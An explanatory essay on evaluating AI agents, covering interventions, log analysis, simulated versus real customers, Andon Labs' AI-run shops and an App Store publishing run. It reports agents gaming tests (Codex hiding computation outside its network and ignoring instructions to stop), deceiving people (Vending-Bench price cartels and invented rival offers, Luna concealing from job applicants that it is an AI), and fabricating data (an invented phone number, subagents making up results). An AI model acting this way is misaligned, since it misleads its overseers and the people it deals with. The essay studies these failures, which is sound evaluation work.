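Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times in their study of AI research agents, but only one intervention removed an obstacle incidental to the task. OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold they used, had a bug that crashed the session, so they changed it to start a new session and direct the agent back to its files. They also gave the agents an extra 24 hours and asked them to rewrite their finished papers because the prose was inscrutable. Clear writing is part of a researcher's job, so the rewrite request helped the agents with the task itself. Such help would have made a success less convincing, but both papers failed even with it, which strengthens the main result.

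People can also help an agent through software. Joel Zhang changed Gemini's Pokémon scaffold during a run, and Carlini wrote a test that let his agents divide up the work on the Linux kernel. Counting the messages people sent the agent would miss both.

### A worked example

Suppose that a task has 40 steps. At each step there is a 2% chance that something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA or a crashed server, blocks the agent, and a 3% chance that the agent makes an error. To keep the sums simple, assume that a single block or error ends the run and that all of these events are independent. The chance that the agent finishes without help is

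(0.98 × 0.97)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

If a helper clears every incidental block, only the agent's own errors can end the run, and the chance rises to

0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30

The helper would step in an average of 0.8 times over a full run of 40 steps (40 × 0.02), yet the success rate more than doubles. A sandbox that never contained the CAPTCHA or the unreliable server would also give a 30% success rate. The sandbox and the helper are therefore equivalent ways to measure what an agent can do without irrelevant obstacles.

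The equivalence fails if the agent could have dealt with the obstacle itself. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents met frequent technical problems and solved all of them except the OpenClaw bug. In one run, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found the cause. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. A sandbox with perfectly reliable machines would not have tested that prediction, and neither would a run in which a helper fixed every problem immediately. A helper who waits can at least see whether the agent notices the problem, asks for help or tries something reckless.

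A sandbox may also remove difficulties that are part of the task. If its forms are simpler than real ones and the agent's error rate falls from 3% to 2% a step, its success rate over 40 steps rises to 45% (0.98⁴⁰). That is higher than the agent would achieve in the real setting, even with a helper to clear incidental blocks.

Helpers make the opposite mistake when they excuse the agent's own errors as bad luck. If they mistake half of these errors for incidental blocks and fix them, the effective error rate falls to 1.5% and the success rate rises to 55% (0.985⁴⁰). Incidental blocks can be difficult to distinguish from the agent's errors. Kapoor and colleagues say that blaming the infrastructure for a crash in their App Store run was a judgement call.

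Whether an obstacle is incidental also depends on what the evaluation is meant to find out. For someone who wants to leave an agent working overnight, the relevant figure is 13%, because nobody will be there to solve the CAPTCHA.

### When a person supplies the ideas

A project from March 2026 shows how much the kind of help can matter. In *Can You Train a Computer?*, Papailiopoulos describes asking two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to make a transformer work as a simple computer. A transformer is the type of neural network behind language models. The agents' transformer had to run programs in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a different part of the program if the result is zero or less. The agents could train the network on examples or set its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour)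 by hand, but they weren't allowed to write the rules of SUBLEQ into it as ordinary code. The network had to be at least 99% accurate on a set of tests.

Both agents first tried to train a network without cheating, and failed. Codex then surrounded its network with ordinary code that did much of the computation, including deciding when to jump, and passed the tests. Claude Code also tried to use ordinary arithmetic. When Papailiopoulos asked whether its design was a real transformer, it replied that it wasn't and built a proper one with hand-set weights, which the rules allowed. Kapoor and colleagues, who include Papailiopoulos, summarise this part of the project by saying that both agents failed and cheated when fully autonomous. That is fair for Codex, but it omits that a question from Papailiopoulos was enough to make Claude Code stop.

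Papailiopoulos still wanted a network that had learned SUBLEQ through training, so he began to steer the agents. He sent Codex about 26 messages, most of which amounted to "try harder". Codex kept using shortcuts even after he told it to stop, and its best network didn't reach 99% accuracy. He sent Claude Code 22 messages of a different kind. In some, he caught it moving part of the computation outside the network. In another, he suggested breaking numbers into bytes, which cut the network's vocabulary from about 65,000 symbols to 256. He calls this arguably the most important reason the training worked. The finished network passed more than 99.5% of about 800 tests on programs it had never seen in training, including multiplication and square roots.

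The two agents received a similar number of messages, so counting interventions alone would have made their help look similar. Codex was also attempting a harder version of the problem, with numbers up to about 8 million instead of 127. Papailiopoulos writes that he would reject the comparison between the agents as confounded if he were reviewing it as a paper. The project is better evidence about collaboration, because with Claude Code doing all the engineering, he solved a small version of a problem that he and a student had given up on after a couple of weeks some years earlier.

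### Tests and log analysis

Codex's first solution passed the tests, and Papailiopoulos learned the full extent of the cheating only when he asked Codex to list its shortcuts. Automatic tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that many coding benchmarks take their tests from real pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The programmers wrote those tests to check one particular change, so a different valid solution may fail them.

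One way to catch both kinds of mistake is to study the logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* describes a method with four steps. Evaluators first decide what they want to find out, such as whether a score reflects real ability or whether an agent did something dangerous. They then check that the log includes everything relevant, including the agent's full instructions. Next they write a rubric for recognising the behaviour they are looking for. If a language model applies the rubric, they compare its labels with people's, preferably on logs they didn't use to write it. Finally, they measure how the behaviour relates to success, for example with a risk ratio:

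*RR* = *P*(success | behaviour) / *P*(success | no behaviour)

If agents succeed in 40% of the runs where they check their work and 20% of the runs where they don't, the ratio of the success rates is 2. This doesn't prove that checking helps, because agents might check their work more often on easy tasks.

The same paper applies the method to 13 models on the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The score was the share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts. The researchers looked for tasks that almost every model failed, asked language models to judge whether the agents had really failed, and then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy. When they removed those tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

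The corrected score may be somewhat too high, because a search that starts with tasks almost every agent failed is good at finding faults that lower scores but will probably miss faults that raise them, such as the τ-bench tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Still, half the tasks is a lot to get wrong, and the problem would not have been clear from the scores alone.

GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about equally well on the benchmark, but in the logs, simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's rules about four times as often.

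One objection to using language models to read logs is that they make mistakes, so someone has to check their work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* answers that looking for a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out a long task. This is convincing for well-defined behaviour, such as an improper refund, but less convincing for questions that even experts find difficult, such as whether research is original or code will be easy to maintain.

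### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares automatic tests with expert judgement on the same work. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's tasks. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one.

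Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

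Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which matters to maintainers but doesn't stop a program from working. Others broke other parts of the code or failed to fix the original problem. The tests also missed these more serious faults.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Unlike in ordinary reviewing, the maintainers had no automatic checks to run, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since. METR found only weak evidence that it had been growing.

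Expert reviewers of finished code can also miss contamination, which occurs when material from a benchmark gets into models' training data. OpenAI says in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated. A maintainer has no reason to reject a good fix that a model remembered from training, and may have no way to tell that the model remembered it.

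The maintainers reviewed the code in private copies of the projects, and the models had written it in ordinary benchmark runs. So METR could learn a lot from expert grading without making the evaluation more open. But the review didn't test how an agent would respond to a maintainer's request for changes, because the agents never saw the comments.

### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues relied on expert judgement because tests can't grade open-ended research well. They call their design a shadow evaluation because each agent worked on the same question as the researchers who later graded its paper.

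The study, published in August 2026, used two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The Personas paper asks whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The TabPFN paper looks for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, without knowing the correct answers.

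Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, web access, and credits for renting graphics processors. It could delegate work to subagents and monitor its spending and remaining time. It could also get reviews from three outside AI tools and from an AI reviewer that was given only the finished paper. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to spend plenty of time exploring before writing, because agents in earlier trial runs had settled on an approach too quickly.

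The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed their own machines and produced complete papers. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but gave the Personas paper an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The reviewers' criticisms show why such work is hard to grade automatically. The TabPFN agent tried a few ways to detect falling accuracy, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no method of that kind could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "proof by example". The Personas agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait largely by counting words typical of it. David Africa, the other reviewer, considered this weak and possibly circular. A program could easily confirm that both sets of experiments had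 run without errors, but it would have more difficulty finding problems like these.

From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five reasons for the failures:

- **Poor judgement about the standard.** The agents relied on small, artificial or hand-picked sets of data and presented weak negative results as real findings.
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** When reviewers criticised the design of an experiment, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of designing a better one.
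- **Failure to abandon dead ends.** The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never fundamentally changed direction in the 110 hours that remained before the original deadline.
- **Poor awareness of resources.** One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, soon after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.
- **Instruction drift.** Both agents gradually stopped following explicit rules, and both papers were longer than the conference allows.

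The agents' AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of internal review, and they raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. This might mean that models can recognise bad research better than they can produce good research. But both papers were bad, so the reviewers might have rejected a good paper too.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with ambitious claims and dropped those the evidence didn't support. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Codex behaved very differently in the SUBLEQ project, but the models and tasks were different too, so it is hard to say why.

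To check whether Claude or OpenClaw caused the failure, the team repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The new agent found a more realistic dataset, but again ran weak experiments and made no original contribution. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, whereas the Claude agents had finished with more than half of their money unspent. Kirgis and colleagues classify both as poor resource management, but overspending and underspending might need different solutions. The repeat is good evidence that the overall failure wasn't specific to one scaffold, but weaker evidence that the two systems failed for the same reasons.

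### How far to trust the reviewers

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. They also co-wrote the study by Kirgis and colleagues. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which an independent reviewer would not have had in mind.

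Bias is unlikely to explain the whole result. Anyone can check the page limits or see that a few failed attempts don't prove a method impossible, and the AI reviewers had no paper of their own to defend. But the exact scores are less certain. METR hid the source of each change and used human work as a baseline, and Kirgis and colleagues did neither. They could have asked independent experts to grade the agents' papers alongside human submissions of varying quality, without saying which were which. But those experts would have lacked the original authors' main advantage as graders, which was their knowledge of the exact question.

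The team that designed the study may also have been biased. Some of its core members are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to start improving itself rapidly in the near future, and a finding that agents can't do original research supports that position. The team disclosed this and asked 12 collaborators for predictions in advance. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so rejection was not surprising. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the core team would like future studies to include "adversarial collaborators", people who expect a different answer.

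People who agree about the logs may still explain them differently. Kirgis and colleagues describe the agents as uncreative, while some of their co-authors think the agents became locked into early beliefs. A fresh start might be enough to help an agent that is locked in, but an uncreative one would still need better ideas. The team could test this by restarting an agent halfway through, without its earlier notes, to see whether it does better.

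### What one run leaves out

A long log is hard to read in full. Reviewers who read a random 5% of one have a 5% chance of seeing something that happened once and a 64% chance of seeing at least one instance of something that happened at 20 separate points (1 − 0.95²⁰). They can improve these odds by choosing passages deliberately and using automated searches, but they still have to know what to look for. Qualitative analysis is therefore more reliable for finding recurring habits, such as settling on an approach too soon, than for finding rare events, which may be the most dangerous.

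Even a perfect reading would describe only one run. *Memphis* (2026) gives an idea of how much repeated runs can differ. Its simulated task is based on a model's real-world attempt and scored by number of lamps. Claude Opus attempted it several times from each of several starting points, with and without a hint. With the hint, differences between attempts from the same starting point accounted for 51% of the variation in scores. The hint seemed to help, but the estimated benefit ranged from 0.3 to 4.4 lamps. Someone who saw only one attempt with the hint and one without could easily have misjudged its value.

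The auditors of these attempts also had to guess what would have happened if events had gone differently. In one case, a worker left a shop without seeing a stand that the agent needed, and the auditor estimated about a 60% chance that this was why the agent didn't get its ninth lamp. Rerunning the simulation from that moment would be a better way to find out, and a sandbox can make this possible.

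The greatest strength of sandboxes is that they make tasks repeatable. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Their sandbox, Thinkingbox, restores the same records before every attempt. After each attempt, a program checks whether the agent made all the right changes and no others. Each model attempted each task 20 times, which would be impractical with real customers.

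Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts but solved only 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have solved almost none of them all 20 times (0.665²⁰ is about 0.03%). Its success rate therefore varied widely between tasks, and was much lower on many of those it didn't solve every time.

These figures also show how strongly a single success indicates that a model can solve a task reliably. The share of tasks that a model always solved, divided by its average success rate, is the chance that a randomly chosen success came from one of those tasks.

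| Model | Successful attempts | Tasks solved all 20 times | Chance that a success came from such a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

If Claude Opus 5 completed one of these tasks once, it could usually do so consistently. The other two models usually could not repeat a success consistently, even though their average success rates were not far behind. An evaluator therefore can't tell from one successful run whether a model is consistent, however closely experts study the log.

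The results don't transfer directly to projects like the C compiler. Thinkingbox tasks typically take fewer than ten actions, and the simulated customers are cooperative and never change their goals. Developers can also train models to pass this kind of automatic check. When Li and colleagues did so with Qwen3.8-27B, its success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, ahead of OpenAI's much more advanced GPT-6 Astra at 58.3%. That lead doesn't show that the small model is better at office work. Training a model to satisfy David Africa or Viet Nguyen would be much harder, which is a good reason to keep asking experts even when a program could produce a score.

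## Simulated people and real people

Li and colleagues' simulated customers were always cooperative, while real customers can be vague, impatient or dishonest. Two research teams have measured how much this difference matters by having people play the customer. The company Andon Labs has gone further and let agents run real shops.

### How a program plays a customer

The simplest substitute for a person is a script, like the fixed lines of the characters in Pokémon Red. A script can't respond to anything its writer didn't foresee, so τ-bench and similar benchmarks instead use a language model with instructions that the agent can't see. In one τ-bench task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but will exchange only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. The simulated customer explains this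 in a chat, the agent changes the order, and a program compares the shop's database with the expected result. Evaluators can simulate a supplier or colleague in the same way.

The simulator controls what the agent learns and when. *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that if a simulated customer gives away information, makes something up or leaves early, the agent is no longer doing the intended task, even if its score stays the same. The paper calls keeping to the instructions "functional fidelity" and distinguishes it from human realism, which a simulated customer can lack even when it follows its instructions perfectly.

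### Replacing the simulator with people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first tested whether the choice of simulator affects an agent's success rate. They ran all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and four different models as the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, a difference of almost 9 percentage points. The agent may have done better with Sonnet 4.5 because that model is more capable, or because it had seen the tasks in training.

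The researchers then recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They split the participants into nine groups by country and, within the US, by age and dialect. Eight groups had about 40 people and the other had 22. Each person played the customer in four tasks from a set of 18, with GPT-4o again as the agent. To choose the 18, the researchers had run the benchmark five times with GPT-4o in both roles, then picked three tasks at each level of success, from no successes in five runs to five.

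The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%, which looks close, but the average hides errors in opposite directions. On the tasks that the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On the tasks it had passed three times out of five, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people instead of 60%. To stop such errors from cancelling out, Seshadri and colleagues calculated the average size of the gap:

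*E* = Σ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

Here *h*ᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level *i*, *s*ᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and *w*ᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. For the American participants, *E* was 15.1 percentage points, about three times the difference between the two averages.

How the researchers chose the tasks probably explains some of the gap on the hardest ones. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It would then tend to do better on later attempts, with either a real or a simulated customer. The same effect can't easily explain the gap on moderate tasks, because the agent's usual success rate on retail tasks was above 60%, so its later results would more likely have risen than fallen by chance. Each difficulty level had only three tasks and 15 simulated conversations,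 so the exact figures are uncertain.

The simulator was also a worse substitute for some people than for others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The average gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 points for SAE and 20.3 for AAVE. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

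### What people do differently

Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers asked questions in 18.8% of their turns and used polite phrases in 39.2%, both about twice as often as people did. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, often because the customer misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. A developer who studied only the simulated logs might work on the agent's use of its tools and neglect its handling of confused customers.

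*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, of 31 simulators with 451 people. The people played the customer in τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks, with three people per task. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, though the typical gap was smaller. It scored lower with four models specially trained to imitate people than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models followed their instructions badly.

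The simulators made the agent's job easier in several ways. A person might open by asking for help with a return, while a simulator would supply a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but 1.0% of GPT-4o's. When things went wrong, people were more likely than simulators to complain or accuse the agent, and less likely to politely suggest another approach. Zhou and colleagues identified these reactions by searching whole conversations for particular words and phrases, so their figures are only a rough measure of how people respond to mistakes.

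People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic grader. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations the grader had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes. Some of this disagreement could come from faulty expected answers, which are common in τ-bench's airline tasks, and some from people not noticing mistakes.

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person may not help. Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to be less polite, which brought its results closer to those of some groups and further from those of others. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings. Some of its behavior became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then checking the main conclusions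 with people on a smaller set of tasks.

The participants in both studies were also acting. They had no parcel to return and no money at stake, and they followed the same kind of written instructions as the simulators. The studies therefore measure the effect of replacing a simulated actor with a human one. A customer with a real complaint, or a real chance of getting something for free, may behave differently from both.

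### From a simulated vending machine to an office shop

Andon Labs began with a simulation. Its founders wanted to know whether an agent could keep making sensible decisions over a very long task, and in 2024 they chose to simulate a vending machine business because it was very simple. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, co-founder Petersson (2026) explains that the agent has to find suppliers, negotiate with them, work out what customers want and set prices. It has general tools such as email and web search. In a later version, several agents run competing machines.

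Petersson reports that the agents formed price cartels and told suppliers about nonexistent lower offers from rivals, without being instructed to do either. He also describes a case where Claude Fable considered withholding a refund for a faulty item because the customer was simulated and nobody would suffer. It is hard to know how such an agent would treat a real customer.

In early 2025, Andon and Anthropic set up a real version, Project Vend, in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop for about a month. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the model's instructions, which were to make a profit and keep its balance from going below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack.

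The shop lost money. According to The Decoder, employees persuaded Claudius to sell them tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* adds that Claudius invented a payment account and, on 1 April, insisted that it could deliver goods in person while wearing a blazer.

The second phase went better. Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and added machines in New York and London. It also gave Claudius a second agent to act as its chief executive and new tools, including payment links that let it collect money before ordering. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though the chief executive was not always strict. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2026) notes that the company kept changing the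 set-up, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the models.

The customers in that office worked for the company that made the agent. The agent faced tougher customers in late 2025, when Andon and Anthropic put a machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom and the staff set about manipulating the agent. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, they talked it into a kind of socialist revolution in which it gave away snacks and even a PlayStation 5. The episode shows that people could exploit the agent, but it doesn't show how often ordinary shoppers would, because journalists testing a machine for a story are not typical customers.

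### The shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm

In April 2026, Andon opened a shop in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired two people, but Andon's staff still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise.

Early problems included confused staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted the store would be profitable within three months, which Andon's founders thought unlikely. The founders were right. An SFGATE reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon that September. The $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales brought in far less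 than the model cost to run.

Some of the missing $40,000 presumably went to stock and fittings rather than trading losses. New shops also often lose money under human managers, and nobody ran the same shop with a human manager for comparison. The result is stronger evidence that Luna failed at its task than that a person would have succeeded.

Luna needed a lot of help to dismiss an employee for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Andon's staff told it to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the worker was suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon reviewed and carried out.

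The shop's employees also make up for Luna's mistakes. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores instructions to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still called Luna a decent manager. A clerk who quietly ignores a bad instruction is intervening in the evaluation, but such help is unlikely to appear in a list of interventions.

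Andon's café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of its agent, Mona. Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. Mona first ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. Andon replaced it with GPT-5.5, which was much harder to manipulate but also turned down an influencer who offered publicity for something free.

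Petersson says GPT seemed to be doing better, but Gemini had managed the café during the unusual period when newspapers were writing about its opening. Any improvement wasn't enough to make the café profitable. According to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, by November 2026 the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and running the model often cost as much as the day's revenue or more.

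### Which failures the simulation showed

Petersson's talk and the reports on the live businesses allow a rough comparison. Something "not reported" may still have happened, particularly since an 18-minute talk can't cover everything in a benchmark.

| Failure | Vending-Bench | Live businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Forming price cartels | Yes | Not reported |
| Misleading people to get a better result | Yes, suppliers | Yes, job candidates |
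| Giving away goods or large discounts under pressure | Not reported | Yes, in the office, newsroom and café |
| Ordering things the staff can't use | Not reported | Yes, in the café |
| Forgetting its own rules for employees | Not reported | Yes, in the shop |
| Treating a lack of sales while closed as a lack of demand | Not reported | Yes, in the café |

daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna chose not to tell some applicants for jobs at the San Francisco shop that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. The simulation had therefore given some warning of dishonesty. The agents' excessive generosity, however, seems to have come as a surprise when they dealt with real customers. This fits Zhou and colleagues' findings about cooperative simulators, because a test can't show that an agent is easily exploited if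 nobody tries to exploit it. A simulator can try if instructed to, as when simulated airline customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the rules.

The comparison isn't controlled, because both the models and the scaffolds differ. Petersson noticed the misconduct in Vending-Bench with Claude Opus 4.6 and later models, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the first office shop, Sonnet 4.6 runs Luna, and the café has used models from two other companies. A single agent ran the first office shop, whereas Fortune (2026) describes Andon's newer businesses as teams in which a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. The choice of model might therefore help explain why the office shop sold tungsten cubes cheaply and why a cartel appeared in Vending-Bench.

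A fairer test would run one model on one scaffold in both a real shop and a simulated copy with the same stock, prices and opening hours, so that only the customers differed. Andon would need several shops, or a very long run, to separate the effect of real customers from luck.

### Turning real histories into repeatable tests

Andon has developed a cheaper way to combine the two. It copies a live business at a chosen moment, including everything the agent has done and said so far, and continues from there with simulated customers and colleagues. Andon can run many copies to see how often the agent makes the same decision, or swap in another model to see what it would do.

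Andon first used this on one of its AI-run radio stations, where Gemini had played a song strongly associated with Nazi marches at a listener's request. One incident can't show how often a model would agree to such a request, so Andon recreated the situation and ran each of four models through it 25 times. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash played it about half the time, sometimes after noting that the song had historical baggage and called for care. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. That doesn't prove they would always refuse, because a model that plays the song 11% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never playing it in 25 attempts (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05).

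This method suits the radio request because a real person had already made it and the model only had to respond. It is less suited to finding out whether a refused customer would come back or a supplier would lower its price, because those people would be simulated and each further exchange would depend more on the simulator. Petersson also says that agents in these copies are much less likely to recognise that they are in a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

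The copies let Andon learn more from each incident without exposing another listener to the same mistake. They can't replace live businesses, because Andon needs real incidents to copy.

### People who never agreed to take part

The participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study consented and received payment. Anthropic's employees and the *Journal*'s staff knew they were dealing with an experiment. Live tests often involve people who have not chosen to take part, such as Apple's app reviewers or people with public email addresses.

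In AI Village, for example, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. An agent can write such emails for almost no money, but each one that arrives takes up somebody's time. If 300 people each spent two minutes on one, they would lose ten hours in total, and the evaluation's budget would not account for that time. The recipients also gain little from the research and may never learn that they were part of it.

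Andon has reduced some of these harms. Stan reports that the company itself employs the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Job candidates had less protection, since some did not know that an AI was deciding whether to hire them. Copying a live business also raises a question of consent, because messages from real employees and customers may become part of a test they never heard about.

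Whether the knowledge gained justifies these downsides is partly a matter of opinion. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon. This criticism is too harsh, because the live businesses exposed failures that Petersson did not report from the simulation. But it is stronger for failures that Andon could have found with willing participants. For example, Andon could have paid people to demand absurd discounts from the café's agent before the café opened.

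*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. The paper is for organisations that run several agents, but its advice applies here too. Andon roughly followed this path, from a simulated vending machine to an office and then to shops open to the public. An evaluator could add a stage before the last one, in which a person approves every message to an outsider. This would have stopped AI Village's unwanted emails, and the log would still have shown that the agents tried to send them.

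## Live websites, services and gatekeepers

Andon's agents dealt mostly with customers and staff. Agents that work online also meet gatekeepers, such as websites that try to block bots and companies that decide which apps people can install. Kapoor and colleagues designed the App Store run to test an agent against a gatekeeper they didn't control.

### The App Store run

The run is called CRUX #1 and is the first in a planned series (CRUX stands for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). Besides writing an app, Claude had to obtain certificates that identify the developer, put a privacy policy on a public web page, complete compliance questionnaires and respond to any objections from Apple's reviewers.

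The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running on OpenClaw. It had a virtual Mac, with control of the mouse and screen, and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The setup took people about eight hours and cost $50 in model use.

Claude then took about 45 minutes to write a simple app for breathing exercises, publish the privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app.

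Nearly all the rest of the money went on checking whether Apple had made a decision. The team had set OpenClaw to wake the agent every five minutes instead of the usual 30, allowing up to 2,880 checks in ten days. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, passed the checks to subagents that didn't need the project's whole history and began keeping shorter daily notes. This cut the running cost to $3 an hour from $35, a rate that would have cost $8,400 over ten days.

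People stepped in five times, as Kapoor and colleagues explain in their essay:

- They logged in to the Apple developer account when the agent asked them to.
- They approved a two-factor login prompt, because Apple's software blocks simulated clicks on such prompts.
- They restarted OpenClaw after it crashed.
- They approved the app's release, a step that Apple's policies reserve for a person.
- They helped the agent when it couldn't find login details they had already given it.

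The team counts only the last of these interventions against the agent. A team member suggested reusing the earlier login details, but the agent found a saved key that let it query Apple's system without logging in, and it resumed checking. Three of the other four interventions were due to Apple's requirements, so a company that wanted an agent to publish apps would still need a person available.

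The agent invented the phone number on Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction. It could have asked the team for a number, as it had asked about the login details. Kapoor and colleagues discovered the invented number only when they reviewed the logs afterwards. They suspect that the agent avoided asking for help because they had told it that they would count unnecessary requests.

The finished app worked, but its sound switch did nothing and the screenshot in its App Store listing had visible formatting errors. Apple approved it anyway, so passing the review is weak evidence that the agent could make a polished product.

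### What a mock App Store would have lost

If the team had replaced Apple with a mock service made up of imitation web forms and a program acting as the reviewer, how much they lost would have depended on how well they built the mock.

| Part of the run | Crude mock that approves everything at once | Good mock |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the app and privacy policy | Kept | Kept |
| Certificates and forms | Simplified or lost | Mostly kept |
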